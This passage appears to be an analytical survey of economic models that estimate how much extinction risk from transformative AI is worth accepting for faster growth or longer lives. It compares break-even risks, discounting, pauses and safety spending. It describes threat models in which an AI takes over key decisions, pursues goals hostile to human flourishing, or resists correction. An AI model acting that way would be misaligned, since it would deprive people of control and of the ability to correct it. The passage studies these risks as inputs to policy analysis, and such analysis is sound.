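A planner could also care about average welfare instead of the total. Growiec and Prettner give population size a weight from 0, where only the average matters, to 1, where only the total does. In Jones's model, with births at 1 percent a year, a weight of one half cuts the 25 percent to 12.5 percent. At a weight of 0, longer lives are worth nothing even if the population grows.

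That last result is hard to accept. Most people would much rather live to 200 than die at 100 and have somebody else live the next 100 years. The birth of new people doesn't compensate a person for dying, and neither way of adding up welfare accounts for this. The case for accepting a large risk for longer lives is therefore strongest on the person-affecting view. It is weaker for anyone who mainly wants humanity to continue, because humanity can already continue while individuals die.

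### One death in ten, or a one in ten chance of extinction

The remaining assumption is that a 10 percent chance of losing everyone is as bad as the certain loss of 10 percent of people. Jones accepts that this may make his model too tolerant of risk. The two are equally bad for his planner only because the population in the model never recovers. If a tenth of people died, every later generation would be a tenth smaller.

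Populations often recover from disasters. Suppose extra births closed 2 percent of the remaining population gap each year, halving it about every 35 years. Under Jones's usual discounting, the certain loss of a tenth of the population would then be half as bad as a 10 percent chance of extinction. With the lower discount rate, it would be about a fifth as bad. Growiec and Prettner write that "we had better not all die on the same day" because extinction leaves nobody to have the extra births.

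Adding a penalty for extinction as large as all the welfare people would have had without AI lowers the break-even risk from 29 percent to 17 percent. That is still more than three times the 4.9 percent that growth alone justifies, so Jones's main point holds even with a large penalty. We can't calculate how large the penalty should be, though, and a planner who gave enough weight to human history and all future generations could bring the break-even risk as close to zero as they liked.

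### Extinction risk and impatience

Growiec and Prettner draw another conclusion from the fact that children can't protect a family against extinction. People who come to believe that extinction is more likely should discount the future more, because they are less likely to be there to enjoy it. If they care about their descendants, they should discount it more than they would after an equal rise in only their own risk of dying, such as from a serious illness. But they will then spend less on projects whose benefits come later, including projects to prevent extinction. This is the paradox in the title, and the researchers think it may help explain why governments neglect such risks.

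Suppose a project would remove a danger that is 50 years away. If other dangers carry a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, humanity has a 61 percent chance of surviving long enough to benefit. At 2 percent a year, the chance is 36 percent, so the project is worth correspondingly less.

A higher yearly risk of extinction also reduces the value of longer lives. If people faced an extra 1 percent a year whether or not they launched the AI, the break-even risk in Jones's one-line formula would fall from 25 to 17 percent, because many of the added years might never come. People take the launch risk only once, and it reduces the expected value of every later year by the same proportion, so it doesn't change how much later years count relative to earlier ones.

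Growiec and Prettner acknowledge an important exception to the paradox. People who believe that a measure will reduce the risk of extinction can expect a longer future and so become more patient. Safety research and a pause in dangerous AI development are both attempts to reduce that risk. People who expect them to work have no reason to give up on them just because the danger is high. The paradox applies mainly to people who believe in the danger but doubt that anything will reduce it.

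## Growiec and Prettner's stricter result

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. They circulated *The Economics of p(doom)* in 2025, revised it in April 2026 and published it in the journal *Economic Modelling* the same year. With γ at 2, the planner in Jones's launch model accepts a risk of up to 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth, while Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts only about 1 in 87,000 for 30 percent growth.

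### From abundance to extinction

The paper models the future as a sequence of four branching points. First, transformative AI may arrive (probability p₁). If it does, it may take over the most important decisions, leaving people unable to interfere (p₂). After a takeover, its goals may conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃). If they don't, the AI may still resist correction when circumstances change (p₄). Researchers call an AI that accepts such correction corrigible.

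Either of the last two failures leads to doom, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of human power:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The other three endings are better. Without such an AI, growth continues much as before. If the AI arrives but people stay in charge, growth speeds up but doesn't explode, because slow human decisions hold the economy back. Only a takeover by an AI that has the right goals and can correct them brings the abundance that the researchers call "cornucopia". Explosive growth therefore requires the same takeover that creates the danger. This is a strong assumption, because if people could get most of the growth while keeping control, they wouldn't need to risk a takeover.

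Doom can come about in five ways. The AI might not care about people, or it might pursue a version of human welfare that is too narrow or too wide. It could have good goals but cause side effects that build up, such as pollution or people's loss of purpose. It could also stop working after everyone has come to depend on it. Some of these would take decades, so the model allows for extinction long after the takeover, while Jones's launch model includes only an immediate risk.

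Nobody has asked experts for the four probabilities separately. Growiec and Prettner choose their own guesses to match well-known public estimates of the total, and warn readers not to attribute the guesses to the people who gave those estimates. Setting all four to one half gives a p(doom) of 19 percent. Setting them to 100, 80, 10 and 10 percent gives 15 percent, within the range Elon Musk has mentioned. The totals are similar, but the chance of doom once a takeover has happened is 75 percent in the first case and 19 percent in the second. The break-even risk applies after a takeover, so a planner with γ at 1 would reject the first risk and accept the second.

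### How much risk the planner accepts

The planner adds up discounted utility over all future years, using

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

where c is consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive. Someone at bare subsistence has a utility of zero, the same as someone who is dead. Without a takeover, consumption grows at 1.75 percent a year, in line with history. After a takeover, the researchers expect growth to follow the supply of computing power, which has historically grown by 20 to 30 percent a year. They try rates from 5 to 40 percent.

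For immediate doom, Growiec and Prettner calculate the break-even risk as Jones does in the launch model, by comparing total welfare without a takeover with total welfare after a successful one. The table shows the results at a discount rate of 3 percent. The results for γ = 1.5 at growth rates other than 30 percent are calculations from the paper's formulas.

| Growth after takeover | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
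|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
| 30% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 40% | 53% | 0.30% | 0.0012% |

One sentence in the paper prints the 0.28 percent as 0.0028 percent, but the table and the later discussion agree on the higher figure.

Growiec and Prettner now treat 1.5 as the realistic value of γ. In February 2026, Growiec's slides for a talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2026), still used 2. Lowering γ from 2 to 1.5 made the planner about 240 times as tolerant of risk.

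More patient planners accept more risk at γ = 1 and less at γ = 2. With 30 percent growth, cutting the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the break-even risk at γ = 1 from 34 to 88 percent. At γ = 2, the same cut lowers it from 0.0013 to 0.0002 percent. Patience also lowers the break-even risk in Jones's model when AI brings only wealth.

### Extinction at a later date

The researchers also suppose that the AI is certain to kill everyone, but only after some number of years. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner at γ = 1.5 would build it if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. The minimum is 379 years at γ = 2 and 42 years at γ = 1. After 42 years, people would be more than 300,000 times as rich as they are today.

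The 196 years and the 0.28 percent are nearly the same result. At a 3 percent discount rate, the time after year 196 makes up about 0.28 percent of the total weight of the future, so certain extinction in year 196 is about as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of extinction now.

Discounting also explains why the planner tolerates more risk from an AI that goes wrong later. Events 50 years away count for 22 percent as much as events today. If the immediate risk is 0.003 percent, the planner accepts a chance of up to 1.2 percent that the AI turns out not to be corrigible and kills everyone after 50 years.

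In another version, the yearly risk keeps rising as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner report that a planner with γ at 1.5 would never build this AI. That can't be strictly right, because an AI with a small enough risk is almost as good as a safe one. Their formulas imply that the planner would accept a risk of about 0.004 percent in the first year, rising very slowly after that. They searched for a break-even value numerically and seem to have taken a failed search to mean that no risk was acceptable. When they put a ceiling on the yearly risk, the search succeeds and finds that the planner would accept a ceiling of up to about 0.009 percent.

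### The number behind the difference

Growiec and Prettner's results depend on how far above subsistence people live today. The paper says that the model starts from today's consumption but doesn't print the figure. It can be worked out from the results. At γ = 1 the break-even risk is

(g₁ − g₀) / (ρ × ln c₀ + g₁),

where g₀ and g₁ are the growth rates without and with the takeover, ρ is the discount rate and c₀ is today's consumption. The printed 45.36 percent requires c₀ to be about 47,000. The same value reproduces the printed figures at γ = 1.5 and γ = 2, so there is little doubt that the researchers used it.

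It means people today consume 47,000 times what they need to survive. The number looks like a yearly income in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year.

At γ = 1 this does little harm, because a year of life is worth ln(47,000), or about 10.8, years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration. At γ = 1.5 a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, and at γ = 2 about 47,000. If the average person consumes $47,000 a year, a year of life is worth about $20 million at γ = 1.5 and $2.2 billion at γ = 2, compared with the $250,000 Jones uses.

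Such values leave almost no room for life to improve. At γ = 2, people already have 99.998 percent of the utility that infinite wealth could give them. Someone with 40 years left would give up at most seven and a half hours of life for unlimited money. At γ = 1.5, they would give up about 67 days. Under Jones's calibration, the figures are almost six years and ten years respectively, which are much easier to believe.

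The next table varies the starting point while keeping growth at 30 percent and the discount rate at 3 percent. The first row comes from the paper, and the others are new calculations using its formulas.

| Starting point | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption 47,000 times subsistence (paper) | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Consumption 47 times subsistence | 68% | 9% | 1.2% |
| A year of life worth 6 years of consumption | 59% | 16% | 8% |

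The second row shows the model's result if a person needed $1,000 a year to survive. That change alone raises the break-even risk at γ = 2 about a thousandfold.

The third row uses Jones's value of a year of life. Its break-even risks are higher than his because growth is 30 percent instead of 10 and the planner discounts the future more. With his growth and discount rates as well, Growiec and Prettner's formula gives 4.9 percent at γ = 2, exactly his result. So the two models are the same for an immediate risk, and the stricter result comes entirely from using a different value for a year of life.

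Jones's value is better because it comes from people's actual choices. It is rough, but even if a year of life were worth 12 years of consumption, the break-even risk at γ = 2 would be about 4 percent, thousands of times the printed figure.

### Medicine is missing

The welfare function leaves out any fall in ordinary mortality, so AI in this model makes people richer but doesn't help them live longer. Growiec and Prettner discuss this omission among their extensions and agree that lower mortality would favor the gamble under any assumptions. They compare lower mortality to a fall in the risk of extinction from other causes, such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids.

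They offer two reasons not to worry about leaving it out. First, AI might also raise those other risks, for instance by designing deadly pathogens. Second, the other risks are tiny compared with the risk from AI. If humanity faced only natural dangers, it could expect to last at least a few hundred thousand years, while the researchers think that an AI without guaranteed good goals would probably cut this to decades.

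This reply works for asteroid strikes but not for ordinary deaths, such as those from cancer, which are the subject of Jones's argument. Ordinary deaths take close to 1 percent of people every year, which is large next to a 3 percent discount rate. Suppose one percentage point of that rate reflects ordinary mortality and AI halves this mortality, as Jones assumes. The effective discount rate after the takeover then falls to 2.5 percent. With the paper's own starting consumption, the break-even risk rises from 0.28 to 17 percent at γ = 1.5, and from 0.001 to 17 percent at γ = 2. If a year of life is also worth 6 years of consumption, the break-even risk is 30 percent at γ = 1.5 and 23 percent at γ = 2.

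Leaving medicine out is reasonable for a planner who cares only about humanity as a whole, like the one in *The Paradox of Doom*, but on the person-affecting view it omits the largest benefit.

### What people would pay for safety

The paper also asks what share of consumption people would give up, every year and forever, to be certain of the good outcome. Growiec and Prettner do this only for γ = 1. They say that people with a higher γ would either not build the AI or pay almost everything they had. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the results are:

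| Danger removed | Share of consumption given up each year |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 10% risk of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| 10% immediate risk, then a 10% risk after 50 years | 93.9% |
| 1% immediate risk, then a 1% risk after 50 years | 25% |

For the United States, the 92 percent would come to $17.3 trillion a year, or 64 percent of GDP. The researchers chose the last row to fit the views of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is negligible. For all the growth and discount rates they try, people would pay at least 10 percent of their consumption to remove even that risk.

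Consumption in this world grows by 30 percent a year, so someone who gives up 87.5 percent of it forever is always about seven years behind where they would otherwise be. The first years would be very hard, since people would have to live on an eighth of what they consume today, but after seven years they would be back at today's level and still getting richer.

Unlike the break-even risks, these results hardly depend on starting consumption. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, people would pay about 80 percent to remove a 10 percent immediate risk at γ = 1, about 91 percent at γ = 1.5 and 88 percent at γ = 2. The recalculation therefore still supports spending much more on safety, but no longer supports refusing AI at almost any risk.

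The figures are still not budgets, because they are the price of removing the danger completely, which no one can currently buy. Jones's spending model, in which money removes only part of the risk, recommends 15.8 percent of GDP in its main case. Growiec and Prettner compare their results with actual spending of around $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Spending has surely risen since then, but it would take many thousand times the 2020 amount to reach even 1 percent of world GDP.

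### Whose risk aversion counts

Growiec and Prettner argue for γ above 1 mainly on empirical grounds. They cite estimates from economics that put γ at 1 or higher for most people, and they keep γ = 1 as a case that is deliberately generous to AI.

Growiec and Prettner are less sure that one person's γ should decide a question that affects everyone. They cite evolutionary research suggesting that people should fear a risk that hits everybody at once more than the same risk spread over separate individuals. That would call for more caution than individual choices imply.

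Like Jones, however, Growiec and Prettner suspect that the heads of AI companies, who could take the gamble for everyone, are unusually tolerant of risk. They infer this from the executives' past success in business, and add that competition could push the executives into the gamble anyway. They conclude that humanity as a whole may act as if it were much less risk averse than the average person, or even as if it liked risk, and they suggest reading the γ = 1 results partly in that light. This may be a good prediction of what will happen, but it isn't a reason to think the gamble would be good for the people who have no say in it.

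They also point out limits in the mathematics. Growth is constant after the takeover, with no slowdowns or surprises. The discount rate is constant too, although it might fall towards zero if medicine made lives much longer. And γ measures both how much people dislike gambles and how willing they are to have less now and more later, so the formula can't describe someone who is very cautious about risk but happy to wait for wealth. A more general formula exists, but Growiec and Prettner leave it for later work.

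## Models in which standing still is also risky

In Growiec and Prettner's model, as in Jones's, people who turn AI down face no extinction risk. That leaves out nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which could kill everyone whether or not anybody builds transformative AI. Both models also treat the risk from AI as fixed, although safety research might lower it. In Bostrom's timing models the risk can fall, but the main danger of waiting is death from ordinary causes. Other economists have dropped either the assumption that life without AI carries no extinction risk or the assumption that AI's risk is fixed, and some find that slowing down can make people less safe.

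### Risk from time and risk from progress

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of risk from technology. State risk comes from living with a dangerous technology. For example, a world with nuclear weapons could have a nuclear war in any year, so the total risk grows with the number of years. Transition risk comes from introducing a new technology, which can be dangerous because nobody has tried it before. This risk comes with the step itself, however long people wait to take it.

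The time risk at one level of technology is the yearly risk multiplied by the years people spend there, so

total time risk = sum over all levels of (yearly risk at that level ÷ speed of progress through it),

and the chance of survival is e^(−total). Doubling the speed at every level halves the total. Stopping keeps the same yearly risk in place forever. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 90 percent chance of lasting a century and a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, and in the end a catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

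Faster technological progress helps only if more advanced technology eventually becomes safe. If the yearly risk settled at some level above zero, a catastrophe would be certain sooner or later, however fast technology advanced.

Pace affects advance risk differently. In Jones's models, each step carries the same risk at any pace, so hurrying doesn't change the total risk, and stopping avoids the risk of the remaining steps. If steps are more dangerous when they come in quick succession, hurrying raises the total.

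Suppose the world has to get through a dangerous stage that takes 100 years at today's speed, and is safe afterwards. At that speed, the yearly risk of 0.2 percent from existing technology adds up to 0.20, and new steps add 0.05. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe for two versions of advance risk.

| Speed | Years in the dangerous stage | Advance risk is the same at any speed | Advance risk rises in proportion to speed |
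|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Forever | 100% | 100% |
| Half of today's | 200 | 36% | 35% |
| Today's | 100 | 22% | 22% |
| Twice today's | 50 | 14% | 18% |
| Four times | 25 | 10% | 22% |
| Eight times | 12.5 | 7% | 35% |

In the last column, the safest speed is today's speed multiplied by the square root of the ratio of time risk to advance risk. Here that is √(0.20/0.05), or twice today's speed.

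In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth brings more consumption and less risk. They also write, in a passage from the same version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest rate is above zero whenever there is any time risk.

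The safest speed can be above zero and still be very slow. If existing technology carried a yearly risk of 0.002 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the safest speed in the example would be a fifth of today's. 2PM, a business newsletter, concludes from the paper that "risk is not eliminated by waiting" and that people should steer but not brake. The mathematics supports the advice not to brake only if the world is already moving more slowly than the safest speed, and nobody has measured either speed.

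### Why richer people might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also offer a reason to expect the dangerous stage to end, which is that people who are already rich will give up more consumption for safety. In their model, the yearly risk is

b × A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they actually consume. They give up the rest by paying for safety or by banning risky technologies. The constant b sets the scale. The exponent α says how much riskier better technology is, and β says how much risk falls when people give up consumption. They assume that β is larger than α, so people can always lower the risk by keeping consumption where it is and spending all of the gains from progress on safety.

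A planner keeps spending on safety until giving up another 1 percent of consumption costs as much welfare as it saves. From then on, the yearly risk the planner accepts is

C^(1−γ) / (β × V),

where C is consumption and V is the value of humanity's future. When γ is above 1, C^(1−γ) shrinks as people get richer, while V can't rise past a ceiling because utility is bounded. The accepted risk therefore keeps falling. At γ = 1.5 it halves each time consumption quadruples, if V stays the same.

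Before that point, consumption is so valuable that the planner spends nothing on safety, and risk rises with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the rise and later fall in risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a pattern in which pollution first grows and then shrinks as a country gets richer. At γ = 1 or below, the risk doesn't fall fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain eventually even under the planner's best policy. A high γ therefore makes growth safer in this model, although it makes Jones's planner wary of AI.

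In their 2024 simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year, and today's yearly risk is 0.1 percent, an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The yearly risk rises for about 25 years and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead would skip ten years of risk and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

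Permanent changes in speed matter more. By the same formulas, doubling the growth rate forever would raise the chance of survival to at least 81 percent, and halving it would cut the chance to 42 percent or less.

Those benefits arrive very late, because the yearly risk falls slowly after its peak and more than nine tenths of the total risk comes after that peak. Over the next 40 years, about the time the average person has left, standing still at 0.1 percent a year would carry a 4 percent risk, compared with between 5 and 6 percent for ordinary growth. So even in this model, anyone who cares only about the safety of people now alive should prefer to stand still.

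The result matters more on the total view. Bostrom's 2003 argument implied that a year's delay was worthwhile if it cut existential risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, because almost nothing was lost by waiting. If waiting carries a 0.1 percent yearly existential risk that AI would eliminate, a year's delay has to make AI about 0.1 percentage points safer, a million times as much. That is close to Greenblatt's own exchange rate, and an eighth of the 0.8 points required if only people now alive count and AI would end all deaths. But AI might not end the danger from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, and it could make both worse.

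### When faster growth raises the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies when every technology accelerates at once, and they show how it can fail when only some do. In their example, protection improves on a fixed schedule that divides the risk by (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. If dangerous technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, total risk is finite and survival is possible. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and survival is impossible.

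This is the failure that matters most for AI. A company that speeds up its models' abilities without equally speeding up its methods for controlling them moves onto a more dangerous path, rather than just moving faster along the same one.

The Kuznets curve also depends on good policy. In the simulation, a century after the yearly risk peaks, people consume less than a third of what their technology allows and give up the rest for safety. Real governments may never do anything like that. A commenter on an early draft objected, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), that fear of being conquered can lead a society to spend on dangerous technology however rich it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, though they think its harm would have to outweigh a large benefit. They also stress that they are not arguing against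 regulation, since growth makes people safer in the model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

The 2024 version seems to address one earlier objection. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad pointed out that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version made consumption the source of risk, while in practice the worst risks plausibly come from technology. In the 2024 version, technology is the source of risk, and the curve still rises and falls.

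Without any safety policy, faster growth still raises total advance risk whenever the risk rises more than proportionally with speed. The same is true under the planner's best policy until the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, about 25 years from now in the simulation. After that, with the simulation's values, a brief acceleration raises the total only if the risk grows faster than the fifth power of speed. This protection depends on safety measures that work against several dangers at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases. Safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself doesn't have this effect. The researchers say that other plausible models would probably give less favorable results.

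### Pauses that lower the risk

Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* keeps Jones's assumption that a halt is safe but lets a pause make AI less dangerous. While it runs, the AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. During a pause, and after people switch the AI off, growth is 2 percent.

Houlden first models a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. He finds that the pause raises welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. The biggest gain is 3.27 percent of the value of the future, while the losses are around 0.4 percent.

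He then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. Where pausing is worthwhile, the best pauses include one of 5 years, which cuts the yearly risk to 0.6 percent, and one of 13 years, which cuts it to 0.27 percent. In his original results, most planners with a higher γ shouldn't pause at all.

In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind those results. The program had stopped at a choice that was better than similar choices without checking very different ones. With the corrected code, a pause is best in more cases.

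Because of the error, Houlden's analysis can miss cases where a long pause is best. With γ at 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, recalculating from Houlden's assumptions gives an optimal pause of about 14 years. The planner then runs the AI for about six years at a total extinction risk of 1.5 percent, compared with two and a half years at 2.5 percent without a pause. The long pause raises welfare by only about 1 percent, though. The calculation also shows a tiny gain from the six-month pause at γ = 2, so Houlden's earlier results may need correcting too.

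The best pause is shorter if waiting is also risky. If each year of waiting carried Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 0.1 percent risk, and launching AI ended that risk, the best pause in the same calculation would fall from 14 years to about five.

Houlden warns that a pause achieves nothing unless people use it for safety work. He also notes that when nobody knows whether an AI is dangerous, waiting has the added benefit of keeping the choice open while people find out. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, and separately Joshua Gans, have studied how fast to adopt AI while society learns about its harms. They mostly ask how to use information, whereas Houlden's planner already knows the risk exactly.

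### Gan's takeoff scenario

The economist Li Gan combines time risk, advance risk and safety research in one model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows an AI company from the point where its models can fully automate software engineering to the point where they beat top human experts at virtually every mental task. The company divides its computing power between customers, research that makes its models more capable and research that makes them safer. The monthly risk is

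(time risk + advance risk × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge).

Safety knowledge protects every later model as well as the current one. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, which may not mean extinction.

The risk of standing still depends on when the company stops. At the start, keeping the existing model carries about a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe per month. At the end of a full-speed run, keeping the final model would carry roughly a 45 percent chance of catastrophe within a month.

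#### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, proposes regulations for the United States. In that example, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent. If the leaders stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up.

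These are the group's judgments, and Gan says they aren't estimates. Gan calculates the productivity of safety research by treating the cap as a 12-month pause at the start and finding how productive research must be to lower the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent. By this calculation, each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later risk. Gan also assumes that time risk and advance risk are equally large. For comparison, Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

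#### Learning first

In Gan's main policy, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for the first 12 months. It then follows the full-speed path exactly a year late. Computing power quadruples in a year, so this takes an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half. The rest continues to go to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

The chance of catastrophe is then 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. The two risks aren't quite comparable, because the 8 percent is based on safety research being only 69 percent as productive as the AI Futures Project's example implies, while the 75 percent is based on full productivity. At full productivity, the policy's risk would be 2 percent.

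The 13 percent loss looks small because most of the five-year value comes late, after the models have improved and computing power has grown. Over the first two years, customers lose all services. A version with 7.5 months of learning reduces five-year services by only 4.1 percent and leaves a risk of 8 percent, but the company can rely on it only if safety research is fully productive.

If safety research produced nothing, slowing down could be worse than going at full speed because the company would spend longer with dangerous models. Capping the computing power used for capability research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making the company use older models for its own research would raise it by 16.8 points. The main policy also depends on lessons from early models still applying to later ones. If half of those lessons lost their value, safety research would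 have to be more productive than the example implies for the policy to work.

A company also has little reason to slow down alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models three companies that take 18 months when they race. The common rule that is best for all three would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk from 75 to about 4 percent. That rule is based only on the companies' own stakes, not the public's.

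#### The conversion Gan declines to make

Gan asks whether a government can promise limits on both monthly risk and delay. The paper reports risk and lost services without converting one into the other, so its main results don't depend on γ or the value of a life. But without a conversion, readers can't tell whether the policy would be worth adopting if the risk were much lower than 75 percent.

In Gan's scenario, slowing down gives customers more services on average, even before counting any lives saved. Gan doesn't weight the services by the chance that customers survive to receive them. Assuming a catastrophe would end all services, customers can expect at most about 30 percent of the five-year value at full speed, because there is only a 25 percent chance of getting through the dangerous period. Under the slower policy, they can expect about 80 percent.

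That stops being true if the full-speed risk is below about 14 percent, assuming the slower policy still removes the same 94 percent of the total hazard. The calculation then has to include the value of lives. Suppose the lost services are worth 13 percent of everything people consume for five years, or 0.65 years of consumption. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and the average person has 40 years left, cutting extinction risk by about 0.3 percentage points would make up for that loss. The policy also delays any cures by a year, and making up for that would require a further cut of 0.8 points if AI would end all deaths.

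Together these come to 1.1 points. If the catastrophe in Gan's model meant extinction, the policy would be worthwhile for people now alive whenever the full-speed risk was above about 1.2 percent, a threshold far below every estimate Gan cites. This result depends on safety research working about as well as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured how well it works.

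## Which assumptions make the results differ

The break-even risk is 97 percent in Bostrom's simplest model and 0.28 percent in Growiec and Prettner's main case. The figures differ because the models make different assumptions about the benefits of AI, the alternative to building it, and which people count. Neither figure depends on how dangerous AI is.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the one-time danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. In the model, people should launch once the yearly percentage improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the yearly risk from those other dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

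The table lists the attempts that produced a number. Scott, Philipson and their colleagues valued longer lives without considering AI, so their rows give the extinction risk that their dollar values would justify.

| Attempt | Unit | AI compared with | Whose welfare counts | γ | Does mortality fall? | Break-even risk or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, simplest model | Life-years | Never | People now alive | 0 | Yes, to 0.07% a year | 97% |
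| Bostrom, timing model | Quality-adjusted life-years | Later | People now alive | 0.26, over years of life | Yes, to 0.07% a year | Launch at 21% if the risk starts at 50% |
| Barnett | Lives | Later | People now alive | 0 | Yes, to zero | 0.8 points per year of delay |
| Greenblatt | Existential risk | Later, with other dangers | Present and future people | Not used | Yes | 0.1 points per year of delay |
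| Bostrom in 2003 | Lives | Later | Everyone | 0 | No | 0.0000001 points or less per year of delay |
| Binder | Chance of survival | Later, with other dangers | Humanity | Not used | No | A few percent |
| Scott and colleagues | Dollars | Never | A 40-year-old American | Implicit in prices | Yes, ten extra years | 21% |
| Philipson and colleagues | Dollars | Never | Americans | Implicit in prices | Yes, no cancer deaths | 3.5% |
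| Jones, yearly risk of 1% | Welfare | A safe halt | Everyone | 1 or 2 | No | 33% or 4% in total |
| Jones, single launch | Welfare | Never | Everyone | 2 | No | 4.9% |
| Jones, launch with medicine | Welfare | Never | Everyone | 2 | Yes, by half | 29% |
| Jones, safety spending | Consumption | The same AI with less safety spending | People now alive | Implicit in the value of a life | No | 15.8% of GDP a year to cut a 1% risk to 0.67% |
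| Growiec and Prettner | Welfare | Never | Humanity as a whole | 1.5 | No | 0.28% |
| Houlden's *The AI Dilemma*, recalculated | Welfare | Later | Everyone | 2 | No | A 14-year pause, then 1.5% in total |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Welfare | A risky halt | Everyone | 1.5 | No | Skipping ten years ahead cuts total risk by 0.7 points |
| Gan | Risk and lost services | A delay of up to a year | Customers | Not used | No | Risk falls from 75% to 8% for 13% of services |

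### Ranking the assumptions

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with the rest of the model held fixed. The last column is the higher break-even risk divided by the lower one.

| Assumption | Change | Break-even risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose welfare counts, if the alternative is later | People now alive → everyone for a million years | 50% → 0.004% | 12,500 |
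| Value of a year of life | 6 → 47,000 years of consumption | 8% → 0.001% | About 7,000 |
| Alternative to launching now | Never → a safe launch in ten years | 97% → 7% | 14 |
| γ | 1.01 → 2 | 35% → 4.9% | 7 |
| Longer lives | No change → mortality halved | 4.9% → 29% | 6 |
| Value of a year of life, smaller range | 12 → 4.5 years of consumption | 4% → 10% | 2.4 |
| Discount rate | 0 → 3% | 97% → 44% | 2.2 |
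| Whose welfare counts, if the alternative is never | One person → everyone | 50% → 50% | 1 |

The rows start from different models, so the order of the ratios of 14, 7 and 6 is uncertain. Ranking by percentage points would put the choice between never and later first, because it takes away 90 points.

Counting future people makes the most difference when AI would arrive later anyway. If the alternative is never having AI, future people lose its benefits too, so counting them may change nothing, as in the last row. Counting them still matters if people have fewer children as lives get longer, because the fall in births can remove Jones's whole gain from medicine.

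The value of a year of life ranks second, but only because Growiec and Prettner's starting point implies an enormous value. Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption, and doubling that figure roughly halves the break-even risk, a modest effect compared with others in this table. Evidence can settle this disagreement more easily than the others.

The 7 percent figure for launching now instead of in ten years assumes that the later launch would be completely safe. If the later launch still carried a 5 percent risk, the figure would be about 12 percent.

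Results become extreme when γ is below 1. Growiec and Prettner also try γ = 0.7. With 10 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, this makes welfare after a successful takeover infinite, so their planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

Planners who get little from wealth would rank longer lives higher. The ratio is 14 instead of 6 at γ = 3, and only 1.6 when γ is close to 1.

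### Why patience can raise or lower the acceptable risk

The discount rate is low in the ranking, but it is the only assumption there whose effect can change direction depending on another assumption. In Jones's model with infinite wealth, putting more weight on the future lowers the break-even risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI brings only wealth, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI also halves mortality.

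The results depend on whether the gap between life with AI and life without it lasts. At γ = 2, unlimited wealth would make a year of life about 17 percent better today but only 2 percent better after a century of ordinary growth. The gain from longer lives, by contrast, is as large for each new generation as for the last. The 91 percent figure assumes a population that grows forever, but the effect goes in the same direction for a single person, as in Bostrom's simplest model.

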